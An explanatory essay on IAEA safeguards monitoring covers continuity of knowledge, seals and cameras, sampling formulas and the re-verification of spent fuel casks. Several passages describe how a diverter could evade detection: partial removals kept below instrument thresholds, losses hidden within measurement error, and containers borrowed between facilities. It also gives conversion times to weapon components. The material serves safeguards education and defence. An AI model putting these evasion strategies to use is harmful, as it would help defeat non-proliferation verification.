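# Loss and restoration of continuity of knowledge in safeguards monitoring

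## What continuity of knowledge is, and what a break in it proves

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors count and measure the material at a facility and compare their results with what the state has declared. Between visits, they depend on seals, cameras and radiation sensors. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken, authentic record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier verification without repeating it. A monitoring gap is a period when seals, cameras, sensors or inspectors did not cover something they should have.

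In a hypothetical store, forty containers of plutonium oxide each hold 2 kg of plutonium. Inspectors have measured the containers, sealed the only door and pointed a camera at it. One Monday the camera stops recording, and a week later it starts again. On the next visit, an inspector can say that the forty containers passed measurement on the earlier date, and that the pictures from before and after the gap show nobody at the door. The camera provides no evidence of whether the containers stayed in place during that week or somebody took them. Whether the inspector can say more depends on the state of the seal, what else was recording, and whether the containers can still be measured.

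### Accountancy, containment and surveillance

Nuclear material accountancy, which means declaring, measuring and balancing quantities of nuclear material, is the basic safeguards measure. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives accountancy "fundamental importance" and treats containment and surveillance as its complement. A facility's books work much like a warehouse's. For a defined area and period, the operator compares the stock that ought to be there with the stock that is:

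material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

Inspectors audit the books and measure some of the material themselves, usually a random sample.

Containment means the walls, containers and other structures that keep anyone from reaching or moving items undetected, so a steel door that somebody could cut and repair without a trace would be worse containment than a sheet of glass. Surveillance means collecting information through inspectors' observation or recording devices. Containment and surveillance keep inspectors from counting an item twice during a stocktaking, protect the IAEA's own equipment and samples, and can "freeze" unmeasured material until an inspector gets to it. Their main use is to confirm that a stock already verified has not changed, which saves measuring it again.

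That saving is large, because inspectors are rarely present. IAEA inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, and in 2024 the agency carried out verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Combining the two years' figures gives about eleven days per location per year. Seals and cameras cover much of the remaining time. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. The seal figure counts checks made during the year, so the number in place on any one day may differ.

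These devices seldom fail. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an annual report by the IAEA to its member states, puts the availability of the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems above 99.9% for the year to June 2025. Availability is defined as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses, so this means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. The figure doesn't show how long each failure lasted or what the failed device was covering, which one would want to know when assessing continuity of knowledge.

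### Seals, second measures and equipment health

A seal shows whether a closure was opened but does not prevent access. A sealing system consists of the seal, the containment around the material, and the means of attaching the seal, such as a loop of wire or optical fibre. The IAEA requires inspectors to examine all three, because an intruder needs to defeat only one. An intruder could cut through the back of a container and weld it shut again without touching the seal or the wire, or splice the wire without damaging the seal body. Replacing the seal with a copy could also leave the system looking intact, so every seal carries a unique identity that inspectors check.

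The containment is often the hardest part to examine. Inspectors can't see the underside of a spent fuel container unless it is lifted. The IAEA can instead attach a seal between the container and an immovable object, and an intact seal shows that nobody has moved the container. *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018) describes a laser scanner that maps tiny variations in a container's surface and compares them with a reference image, which would reveal a cut and a new weld. IAEA inspectors used such a scanner on dry storage casks in Canada in 2024.

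Seals come in two broad types, passive and active. Passive seals have no power source. The long-serving metal type goes back to headquarters for verification after removal, and the IAEA is gradually replacing it with one that inspectors can check on the spot. Active seals contain a battery and electronics that monitor the loop continuously and log each opening and closing. Either type would help a great deal with the week when the camera in the plutonium store was off. An intact passive seal covers the whole period since an inspector attached it, so if the door, the loop and the seal all pass examination, nobody used the door that week. An active seal would also record when any opening happened, which would show whether it was during that week.

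Dual containment and surveillance applies two measures to the same material. The IAEA normally uses it where the material is difficult to verify, such as spent fuel in closed casks. It raises confidence in the results and reduces the need for re-verification, which means identifying, counting or measuring previously verified items again. The benefit depends on the two measures failing independently. Two cameras on one power supply would both fail in a blackout, so a camera paired with a passive seal, which needs no power, gives much better protection.

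Equipment also produces state of health data, which show whether a device is working, whether a fault limits it and whether anyone may have tampered with it. If the store's camera transmits these data regularly, staff in Vienna learn of the failure on the Monday and can send a technician, so the gap lasts days rather than months. The data may also point to a cause, such as a failing battery or an opened housing, but they do not recover the missing pictures.

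### A lost link and a lost record

A report that cameras have "gone offline" is ambiguous, because a camera can stop transmitting but keep recording. Many IAEA systems send their data to headquarters or a regional office and also keep an internal recording as a backup. The IAEA describes its current cameras as having tamper-indicating housings and long-lasting batteries that keep them running for extended periods without outside power. If only the link fails, the camera keeps recording. Inspectors who later collect the recording and confirm that it is authentic and complete can close the gap, although they will have lost timely warning in the meantime, which may matter a good deal.

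The history itself is lost if the device stopped, its memory filled up, somebody destroyed it, or inspectors never get it back. It can also be lost while the link is working, because the IAEA does not accept information from equipment with a compromised security-critical component, since it can no longer authenticate that information. Inspectors cannot draw an independent conclusion from such a camera's pictures, even if it recorded without interruption for a year.

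### An outcome, first attained and then kept

Finch and colleagues, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and two Swedish agencies, argue that continuity of knowledge is an outcome that inspectors must first attain and then maintain, rather than an activity such as running cameras. They define it as uninterrupted and authentic information that is good enough to conclude definitively that nobody is diverting the material from peaceful use.

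A seal on an unmeasured drum shows that the contents have not changed since sealing, but not what they are. Only a measurement can establish a baseline, the verified starting inventory against which inspectors judge later changes. After an interruption, switching the cameras back on starts a new record but does not connect it to the old one. To connect them, inspectors need either a second monitoring measure that kept working through the gap or a new baseline.

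The definition requires an uninterrupted record, which suggests that continuity of knowledge is either kept or lost entirely. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, an article by researchers at Purdue University, Sandia and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the bulletin of the European safeguards research association, takes a more graded view. It describes confidence in continuity of knowledge as a function of several factors, including the time since the last measurement, the surveillance in place, the authentication of the data, what is known of past system failures, and the number and type of data collections. The two positions are probably compatible, because any gap interrupts the camera's record of the store but may reduce an inspector's confidence that all forty containers are still there by a little or a lot. That confidence would hardly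 fall if, a month after a full measurement, a camera of a model with a known battery fault went out for a week while the seal stayed intact.

### What an anomaly proves

According to the IAEA, an anomaly in containment and surveillance "does not necessarily indicate that material has been removed", and it is finally resolved by verifying the nuclear material itself.

The first rule exists because monitoring can be interrupted for innocent reasons. People break seals by accident or in an emergency, and sometimes the state and the IAEA agree beforehand that an operator may remove one after giving notice. If a measure has been interrupted or may have to be, the IAEA must be told by the fastest means available, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the IAEA also lists tampering with its devices among the ways of concealing a diversion, so a failure is some evidence of one. As an illustration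 with invented numbers, suppose that a diverter always disables the camera, that cameras fail innocently in one period out of a thousand, and that the chance of a diversion in any one period is one in a hundred thousand. A camera failure then raises the chance of a diversion almost a thousandfold, to about 1%. That is ample reason to measure the material, but far too little to support a finding of diversion. The result depends on the starting assumptions, and the same failure would be much stronger evidence if the state had just turned inspectors away.

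The second rule works because matter is conserved, so plutonium that has gone into a weapon cannot also be in the store. If inspectors identify all forty containers and find the right amount of plutonium in each, nothing is missing, however long the camera was off. Counting the containers is not enough, because a diverter can leave dummies behind. Measuring one store is not always enough either, since a state could borrow material from another facility for the length of the inspection. Inspectors can guard against that by visiting both sites at once, or by sealing one while they measure the other.

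Until somebody measures the material, a break in continuity of knowledge supports only a modest claim, and the IAEA limits itself to one. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to its governing board, the agency says it told Iran that without access, reports and declarations it would not be able to conclude that there had been no diversion. This statement describes the evidence the IAEA holds, but it is easily misread as an accusation of diversion or dismissed as a formality.

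### Three things a gap can hide

Re-measuring the forty containers shows what is in the store now, which is nearly everything an inspector wants to know about a store. Re-measuring the declared stock is not enough at a reactor or an enrichment plant, because people can use the facility during a gap in monitoring and leave that stock unchanged.

The IAEA gives an example of misuse in which an operator puts undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and takes them out again. Suppose this happens while monitoring has lapsed for a year. Returning inspectors may find every declared fuel assembly in its place and so establish what is there now, but they will have more difficulty establishing what was done during the lapse. A monitor measuring the coolant's temperature and flow could have shown this had it been running, since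 together these give the reactor's actual power. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and analyse the particles they pick up, which may reveal past handling of nuclear material, but a trace of plutonium on a wall is poor evidence of how much was handled. They cannot determine what was made and taken elsewhere by inspecting the reactor building, because the plutonium is no longer there.

So the present stock, past activity, and products made and moved each need their own evidence, and a gap in monitoring may ruin the evidence for one without lasting damage to the evidence for another. The IAEA divides its general objectives in a similar way. In most states, it seeks to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

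### Items, bulk material and the clock

The store is also an easy case because it holds items, such as containers and fuel assemblies, that inspectors can identify individually and check against a list. Bulk material, such as powder, gas or liquid moving through a processing plant, can't be identified this way, and every measurement of it has some error, so a bulk plant's books almost never balance to zero. The IAEA tests whether the material unaccounted for is larger than measurement error can explain, typically by checking whether it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. If the standard deviation of a plant's plutonium balance is 4 kg, a loss of almost 8 kg can pass the two-deviation test. A diverter who knows this can take material and record the remaining stock honestly, leaving a shortfall that looks like measurement error.

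After a monitoring gap, inspectors can still measure a bulk plant's closing stock as accurately as before. But the material balance also includes increases and decreases during the gap, and if no independent instrument recorded them, the operator's books are the only source for those figures.

The 8 kg in that example is the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, the approximate amount from which it assumes a weapon could be made. The figure allows for losses in processing and is not a critical mass. The IAEA also estimates a conversion time, the time needed to turn a given form of material into metal weapon components. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the conversion plants, tested the processes and prepared the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It excludes transport to the plant and final assembly.

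| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of either, such as oxides | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, in irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Under the IAEA's standard criteria, these times determine how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The agency sets timeliness goals, which are targets for how often and how intensively inspectors must verify. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that the goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month. The agency also says that the longer it cannot verify declared material, the greater the risk that it cannot give assurance about that material.

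In the plutonium store, four containers make up a significant quantity, and the conversion time for oxide is one to three weeks. That should be compared with the time from removal to discovery, rather than with the length of the gap in surveillance. Removing four containers might take an hour, so it could happen at the very start of the week without the camera. If the inspector arrives three weeks after the camera came back on, a diverter may have had four weeks. A short gap followed by a late inspection can therefore be worse than a long gap with an inspection on its last day.

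### What the law lets inspectors ask

How far inspectors can follow up a gap depends on the agreement with the state. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons, covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including material it has failed to declare. The IAEA's routine work under such an agreement still centres on declared material and facilities. An additional protocol, which a state accepts separately, obliges it to report on more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors what the IAEA calls complementary access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, explains this as access to facilities, sites and locations beyond those the comprehensive agreement opens.

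An additional protocol makes little difference for the store, since the comprehensive agreement already lets inspectors in to measure the containers. It matters a great deal for products that were made and moved, because any evidence would be outside the facility where the gap occurred. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, and 138 with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol.

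The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. It must first find no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared facilities, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states have this conclusion and another 63 are still being evaluated. A monitoring gap can prevent the conclusion even when nobody blames the state for it. According to the same statement, the IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukrainian control kept inspectors from verifying some previously declared material, although the agency found no indications of a proliferation concern.

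## A broken seal at a cooperating facility

A hypothetical store, larger than the one with forty containers, holds 400 containers of plutonium oxide behind a single door. Each contains 4 kg of plutonium. IAEA inspectors have measured the contents, attached a passive seal to the door and pointed a camera at it. An inspector last checked the seal three months ago and found it intact. On a Tuesday morning, staff find the seal's wire snapped and the corridor lights off. A driver remembers hitting the door frame with a pallet truck at the end of Monday's shift.

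Nobody here has diverted anything, but the inspectors can't assume this, because a diverter might well give the same explanation. They have to establish when somebody could have used the door unseen, and then whether the plutonium is still behind it.

### Notice and freezing

The operator's first job is to report the break. Canadian regulations require a licensee to tell the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) immediately about a broken safeguards seal or an interruption to safeguards equipment, and about anything the licensee has done or plans to do in response. British operators report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which informs the IAEA. ONR's *Notification Guidance for Nuclear Safeguards Incidents* (2025) says operators should report immediately if they lose a seal, find signs of tampering on it, or discover that somebody outside the IAEA has detached it without following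 the agreed process. They have a day to report a blocked camera, a power cut that stops surveillance, or failed lighting. Both kinds of incident need a follow-up report. Under ONR's guidance, the store's operator would have to report the wire at once but could wait until Wednesday to report the lights, though it would make sense to report both together.

Prompt notice does almost nothing by itself to rule out diversion, since a diverter who had just broken a seal would also have good reason to report it. It mainly saves time, because the IAEA can ask the operator to keep the broken pieces, leave the door shut and get the lights working, and inspectors can set off sooner.

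The store then needs to be frozen until an inspector can measure the material. The simplest way is for the operator to keep the door shut, in view of a working camera, until an inspector arrives with a temporary seal. The IAEA mentions a state that lets facility operators apply the agency's electronic seals to items they are shipping, and a similar arrangement here would let staff seal the door sooner, within the hour. Freezing prevents further changes, so nobody can return missing containers or bring in substitutes before the inspectors start measuring, but it gives no information about what happened on Monday night.

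### Narrowing the gap

When the inspectors arrive, they examine the seal, the wire and the store. The seal's markings can rule out a copy, intact walls and hinges make it unlikely that anyone got in another way, and the broken ends of the wire may look more like an accidental break than a clean cut. But someone could still have opened the door after the wire broke. The IAEA treats a seal check as a yes-or-no test, and an accidental break makes the test inconclusive because the wire looks the same either way.

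The seal alone would leave a gap of up to three months, but the camera's pictures show a closed door and an intact wire until 17:52 on Monday, when the truck hits the frame and tears out the cable for the lights. The pictures are then black until 08:00 on Tuesday. The camera's state of health data confirm that it had power throughout and that nobody opened its housing. The inspectors can therefore rule out a removal through the door at any time except those fourteen hours.

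An active seal would have logged when the loop opened, which helps most where there is no camera. It could not have recorded anyone using the door later that night, because the loop was already open. A radiation passage monitor, which detects nuclear material going through an opening, would do better because it works in the dark. If one had run all night at this door and detected nothing, the inspectors might reasonably do only a limited recount.

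There was no such monitor here, and fourteen hours is ample time to remove two containers, which together hold a significant quantity. The inspectors can still examine the operator's accounting and operating records, which safeguards agreements require operators to keep for at least five years. IAEA guidance describes this examination as a fundamental part of verification. The accounting records give a date and a batch identity for every change of stock, so an inspector can look for movements on Monday night. Consistent records that show no movement make it less likely that somebody moved a container for a legitimate reason and forgot to mention it, but they do not rule out diversion, because the operator wrote them. Any contradictions would help the inspectors decide where to look.

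### Gross, partial and bias defects

The inspectors now have to re-verify the contents. The IAEA calls a statistically significant difference between the declared and measured amounts of material a defect. It distinguishes three levels: a gross defect, where all or most of the declared material is missing; a partial defect, where some fraction remains; and a bias defect, where only a small fraction is missing.

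These levels call for different measurements. A container full of sand is a gross defect, and a simple check for the right kind of radiation would expose it, but a half-empty container might pass. To find a partial defect, inspectors can use a neutron coincidence counter. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, and the counter detects neutrons that arrive almost together. If inspectors know the plutonium's mix of isotopes, they can use the rate of these detections to estimate how much plutonium is present. A bias defect of 1% may be too small for this method. Finding it could require precise weighing and laboratory analysis of a sample, which is slow and means opening the container.

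The whole routine depends on being able to measure the items at all, which is much harder with spent fuel in closed casks.

### How many containers to measure

An inspection team might measure forty containers one by one. With 400 it would normally draw a random sample, and the IAEA uses this basic formula for the sample's size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up to a whole number

Here n is the number of containers to measure and N is the number in the store. The inspectors are prepared to accept a probability β of missing a diversion, so they aim for a detection probability of 1 − β. D is the smallest number of containers a diverter could empty to obtain M, the amount whose loss the inspectors want to detect. If each container holds an amount x, D is M/x, also rounded up.

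The formula comes from the chance that inspectors miss every emptied container. If they pick n of the N containers at random, each container has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all D emptied containers are left out is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. It is a close approximation and assumes that the inspectors recognise every emptied container they measure.

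In the store, M is 8 kg and x is 4 kg, so D is 2. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, which it calls high, medium and low. The inspectors need 274 measurements for 90%, 118 for 50% and 43 for 20%.

If each container held only 0.5 kg, D would be 16, and 54 measurements would be enough for a 90% chance of detection. The diverter would have to empty sixteen containers, and the inspectors would need to measure only one of them. With 54 of the 400 containers in the sample, each emptied container has about an 87% chance of being missed, but the chance of missing all sixteen is only about 10%. If only two containers were emptied, the inspectors would have to reduce each one's chance of being missed to about 32% to reach the same 10%, which means measuring more than two-thirds of the store.

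Storing the same amount of plutonium in smaller containers can increase the work. The store with 0.5 kg containers holds 200 kg of plutonium, while the other holds 1,600 kg. Repacking the 1,600 kg into 0.5 kg containers would fill 3,200 of them, and 90% detection would then take 429 measurements. That is a much smaller share of the containers, but over 50% more measurements than before repacking.

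A diverter does not have to empty containers, either. Taking 2 kg from each of four also yields 8 kg, and so does taking 40 g from each of 200. Putting the amount removed from each container in place of x gives these sample sizes for the store with 4 kg containers:

| Removed from each affected container | Containers affected (D) | Sample for 90% | Sample for 50% | Sample for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
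| 4 kg (all of it) | 2 | 274 | 118 | 43 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 176 | 64 | 22 |
| 0.4 kg | 20 | 44 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.04 kg | 200 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

When a diverter takes a little material from each of many containers, a sample is likely to include some of those containers, but the loss from each is hard to detect. Inspectors can therefore check many containers quickly and a few precisely, which the IAEA calls a nested sampling plan. A diverter would probably aim for the middle of the table, taking enough from each container to keep D low but too little for the quick check to detect.

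The table also assumes perfect instruments. Detection probability depends on both the chance of selecting a defective container and the chance of identifying it as defective. If two containers are defective and inspectors measure 274, using an instrument that flags a defective container only half the time lowers the detection probability from 90% to about 57%.

Instruments can also raise false alarms. If each measurement had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 274 measurements in an untouched store would produce between two and three on average. When inspectors find defects in a sample, the IAEA's methods provide for a follow-up sampling plan. A single odd reading is mainly a reason to measure that container again with a better method.

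Measuring 274 containers may take several days, so the inspectors use seals or cameras overnight to keep the measured containers separate from the rest. Once the results agree with the declaration, they attach a new seal to the door, record its identity and test the camera. It would also make sense to put a protective guard over the seal and move the lighting cable out of reach of trucks. From that day, the inspectors can again rule out use of the door if the seal is intact, but the baseline is now the recount, which relies on probability for the 126 containers outside the sample.

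### Breaks on record

Ontario Power Generation (OPG), a Canadian utility, lists the reportable events at its nuclear waste facilities. OPG's *2024 nuclear waste management event report* includes an accidentally broken IAEA seal on a cabinet of IAEA equipment at Pickering in the last quarter of the year. OPG's *2025 nuclear waste management event report* includes another broken IAEA seal at Pickering, on a dry storage container for spent fuel, in the third quarter. The lists give only a title for each event, without a cause or an outcome. The container seal matters more directly because it protected nuclear material. The cabinet seal protected the IAEA's own instruments, so inspectors would want to know whether they could still trust the data.

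Equipment fails in ordinary ways too. According to CNSC's *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2024*, the operator Bruce Power reported one case of damaged IAEA equipment and one unplanned power interruption to safeguards equipment in 2024. The report rates the safety significance of both as negligible, but that rating concerns radiation and accidents, not continuity of knowledge.

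None of this gives a failure rate. One broken seal a year at Pickering could be many or very few, depending on how many seals were in place. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* covers 31 IAEA inspections at four British facilities but gives no count of broken seals or failed cameras. There does not appear to be a published worldwide figure either. A failure rate would be useful because how suspicious a break should look depends heavily on how often seals break by accident.

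### An estimate with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of a clean recount at the store. Suppose the chance of a diversion in a given period is 0.1%, a diverter always breaks the seal, and the seal breaks by accident in 2% of periods without a diversion.

In 100,000 such periods there would be 100 diversions, each with a broken seal. The seal would also break in 1,998 of the 99,900 periods without a diversion. Of the 2,098 broken seals, 100 would involve a diversion, so a break raises the probability of diversion from 0.1% to about 4.8%.

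Now the inspectors recount with a detection probability of 90% and find nothing wrong. Of the 100 diversions, they would miss ten. All 1,998 innocent cases would also pass, assuming that follow-up measurements clear up any false alarms. The probability of diversion is now 10 in 2,008, or about 0.5%. This is much lower than before the recount but still five times what it was before the break, because the break multiplied the odds of diversion by 50 and the recount divided them by only 10. To return to the original probability, the inspectors would need a detection probability of 98%, which means measuring 344 of the 400 containers. A recount at 50% would leave the probability at about 2.4%.

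The cause of the break matters at least as much. In the story, one truck broke the wire and cut the lights. Suppose instead that the lights had failed separately, that this also happens by accident in 2% of periods, and that a diverter would always arrange both failures. Both would then occur in about 40 of the 99,900 innocent periods and in all 100 periods with a diversion. The probability of diversion would be about 71% before the recount and 20% after a clean one. The picture of the truck hitting the frame is therefore valuable evidence that one accident caused both failures, even though it doesn't show what happened in the following fourteen hours. Regulators want a follow-up report as well as a telephone call for the same reason.

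I would not put weight on any of these percentages, or on more careful versions of the calculation. Nobody outside the IAEA seems to have the accident rate, and the prior probability of diversion is as much a political judgement as a technical one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, found the contribution of containment and surveillance "very difficult to quantify". It also concluded that inspectors can never establish compliance definitively, though they may be able to demonstrate a violation beyond doubt.

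### Borrowed and returned

Even a perfect recount of all 400 containers cannot show that they stayed in the store during the gap.

This matters if someone is hiding a shortage at another facility. Suppose the lights had been off for a week, and a fuel plant elsewhere in the country was 8 kg of plutonium short because of an earlier diversion. If IAEA inspectors were due at the plant on Wednesday, somebody could take two containers from the store to cover the shortage during the inspection and return them on Friday. The recount at the store would correctly find nothing missing, but the inspectors at the fuel plant would have reached a false result with no reason to doubt it.

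A recount at the store can't expose this, but the IAEA can check which other facilities it inspected during the gap and consider repeating those inspections. Narrowing the gap therefore reduces the number of inspections to reconsider, a benefit the sample-size formula doesn't include. There may be several in a week but probably none in fourteen hours overnight, when there would also hardly be time to move two containers to another plant, have them inspected and return them.

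Early freezing makes it harder to hide a shortage in the store itself with borrowed containers, because the borrowed containers would have to be inside before Tuesday morning. Checking each container's identity also helps, although somebody could move borrowed oxide into the original containers.

A clean recount also doesn't show whether anyone entered the store without touching the plutonium. A visitor could have tampered with IAEA equipment inside, so the inspectors would want to check that as well. Somebody may even have broken the seal deliberately to learn how quickly the IAEA responds. That seems far-fetched after one accident with a pallet truck, but repeated accidents would make it less so.

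### An alarm with nothing left to check

The repair works in the store because the suspect material should stay in place. In enrichment plants, by contrast, uranium hexafluoride gas keeps moving through the pipes as centrifuges spin it to raise the share of uranium-235. In the years before 2009, the IAEA had approved a new model approach for these plants that relied more on instruments in the process area. Curtis (2009), in *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring*, objected that an instrument that detects abnormal material is of limited use unless something also contains or monitors that material until inspectors arrive.

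Suppose a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5%, and an instrument on a pipe reads 20% for an hour. By the time inspectors arrive, the gas has left the pipe. They measure the storage cylinders and find only what the operator declared. The instrument may have been wrong, the operator may have diluted the gas, or somebody may have taken it away. Curtis argues that it is unclear what inspectors can do next in such a case. Measuring the material is usually what finally resolves an anomaly, but inspectors can't measure it if nobody knows where it is. Swipe samples from the equipment might confirm that uranium enriched above the declared level had passed through, but not how much.

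The proposed remedies usually involve many cameras, or seals that the plant's own staff apply after an alarm. Curtis notes that these may themselves need a backup system. It is hard to rely on an operator under suspicion to apply the seals, and a camera watching a cylinder can also fail.

One partial answer is to pause the process until instrument data match the operator's declaration. The IAEA describes near-real-time systems that compare declared events with instrument data and, if the two agree, can notify the operator that the next step may go ahead, such as welding a spent fuel canister shut. An enrichment plant could in principle hold each product cylinder until the readings for the gas inside it matched the declaration. The delay might burden the operator, and it would not help with gas that left the process before reaching a cylinder, which is the case that should worry inspectors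 most.

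## Spent fuel sealed in casks and repositories

Spent reactor fuel stays where it is, unlike gas in an enrichment plant, which may be gone before inspectors arrive. But inspectors can lose the ability to measure the fuel.

Fuel leaves a reactor as assemblies, each a bundle of roughly 100 to 250 metal rods, and cools for years in a pool where inspectors can examine it from above. The operator then usually moves it into dry storage casks. A typical cask is about 3 m wide and 5 m high and holds 20 to 30 assemblies. Its thick shielding stops most of the radiation that inspectors would want to measure. The fuel is then "difficult-to-access material", which nobody can measure without great effort.

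### One chance to measure

The IAEA requires a check with a high detection probability before fuel becomes difficult to access. Fuel in a pool gets repeated inspections. If each one has a 50% chance of finding a given defect, four independent inspections have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. Fuel going into a cask gets one last check, and any mistake stays in the baseline for as long as the cask is shut.

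*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) works out what it takes to verify a pond's inventory with three instruments. Two detect the faint glow that spent fuel produces in water. The third, a gamma tomograph, surrounds an assembly with detectors and reconstructs a cross-section of it.

| Instrument | Smallest removal it reveals | Time per assembly |
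|---|---|---|
| Simple glow viewer | All the rods | 3 seconds |
| Digital glow viewer | 30% of the rods | 1–2 minutes |
| Gamma tomograph | One rod | 7 minutes |

In one example, a pool holds 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 rods and 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter could get a significant quantity of plutonium by taking four whole assemblies or one rod from each of 384 assemblies. For a 90% detection probability, inspectors need to examine 379 assemblies with the tomograph, 543 with the digital viewer and 172 with the simple viewer. These measurements would take an experienced inspector 53 hours, compared with 17 hours for a 50% probability. The many tomograph measurements guard against a diverter who takes 28 rods from each of 14 assemblies, which is just too few per assembly for the digital viewer to detect. The calculation leaves out dummy rods that imitate the signal of spent fuel.

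Once the cask is closed, the IAEA requires dual containment and surveillance. Haddal, Finch and colleagues explain in *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Nuclear Waste Destined for Geological Repositories* (2018) that if the IAEA judges these measures successful, nobody has to measure the fuel again, even when it reaches the plant that packs it for disposal. That could take a long time; *Safeguards Approaches for Very Long-Term Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2013), a report from Argonne National Laboratory, considers storage for more than a century.

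If every seal and camera on a cask fails during that time, inspectors know what was loaded into it but not whether the same fuel is still inside.

### Reopening the cask

The most thorough remedy is to open the cask and repeat the original measurement, which would give inspectors a baseline as good as the one they lost. The operator takes the cask to a pool or a hot cell (a heavily shielded room with remote handling equipment) and lifts the assemblies out one by one. In a pool, the tomograph could examine 24 assemblies in less than three hours and find a single missing rod.

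Nearly all the cost of reopening a cask comes from handling it. The operator has to move the very heavy cask, open it, unload it, reload it, dry it and close it. Durham, Poulson and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks*, call the procedure costly and disruptive but give no figure. The cost would depend on the site, because a storage site that remains after its reactor has closed may no longer have a pool for unloading the fuel.

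Workers would receive some radiation too. Durham and colleagues found about 0.2 millisieverts an hour at the surface of a cask whose fuel had left its reactor in the 1980s. Five hours beside it would give a worker 1 millisievert, the usual annual limit for members of the public, though the limit for nuclear workers is considerably higher. Fuel that had cooled for less time would probably give a higher dose.

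### Comparing radiation signatures

Some neutrons and gamma rays escape through a cask's shielding. If inspectors record their pattern when the cask is closed, they can measure it again after a gap in monitoring and compare the two. This is likely to be quick because the fuel supplies the radiation and the cask stays in place, so the dose and cost per visit should be low. The main expense is recording the pattern of every cask in advance, including the many that will never need to be remeasured.

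The method is good at ruling out an empty cask but poor at detecting a single missing assembly. According to Durham and colleagues, the radiation scatters too much on its way out of the cask to show whether individual assemblies are missing. A comparison also has to allow for radioactive decay and for different background radiation at the reactor and the store. The correction for decay depends partly on the operator's records of how the fuel was used.

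Most of the neutrons from fuel a few decades old come from curium-244, which has a half-life of 18 years, so the neutron rate falls by nearly 4% a year. Removing one of 24 assemblies would also lower it by about 4% if all of them contributed equally. After twenty years, decay alone would have more than halved the signal, and inspectors would have to correct for it accurately enough to detect that 4% difference. The Argonne report recommends signatures that remain valid for long periods and casks designed for verification, but neither recommendation helps with existing casks that have no recorded signature.

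### Imaging with cosmic-ray muons

Muons are charged particles, similar to heavy electrons, that cosmic rays produce in the upper atmosphere. About 10,000 of them cross each square metre of ground every minute, and many have enough energy to pass through a loaded cask. Detectors on either side record each muon's path in and out. The typical angle of deflection, θ, is roughly

θ = (13.6 MeV / βcp) × √(L/X₀)

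where βc is the muon's speed, p its momentum and L the thickness of material it crosses. X₀, the radiation length, is a property of the material and is much shorter for uranium than for steel or concrete. Fuel therefore deflects muons strongly, and a gap in the fuel shows up as smaller deflections. The square root makes single assemblies hard to find, because removing one from a row of six reduces the typical angle by at most 9%.

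In 2016, Durham and colleagues measured muon deflection through a cask at Idaho National Laboratory with 18 of its 24 positions filled. In a column with one assembly instead of four, the deflection was 7 standard deviations below the figure for a full cask, which leaves hardly any doubt that assemblies were missing. In a column with five assemblies instead of six, it was only 2.3 below. A column with all six was 1.6 below, which the researchers attributed to muons that had crossed emptier columns nearby. That explanation may well be right, but the measurements barely distinguish a full column from one missing an assembly. The researchers estimate that another month of data would have halved the uncertainty for the column with five.

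The experiment took about 90 days because the detectors covered less than half the cask's width and had to be moved several times. Wind also shook one of them and spoiled the data for one side. Durham and colleagues point out that 90 days meets the IAEA's three-month timeliness goal for irradiated fuel. This assessment seems generous, since the time between a removal and the start of the measurement also counts. The researchers expect a purpose-built instrument to be about four times faster.

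A European project called MUTOMCA has since built larger detectors, with tubes 4.5 m tall, and tested them at a store in Grafenrheinfeld, Germany. *Muon tomography for re-verification of spent fuel casks* (Bonomi, Andreetto and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign of just over five weeks on two casks, one full and one with three dummy elements among the fuel. Radiation from the cask added about eleven false signals to each recorded event, so the team wrote software to filter them out.

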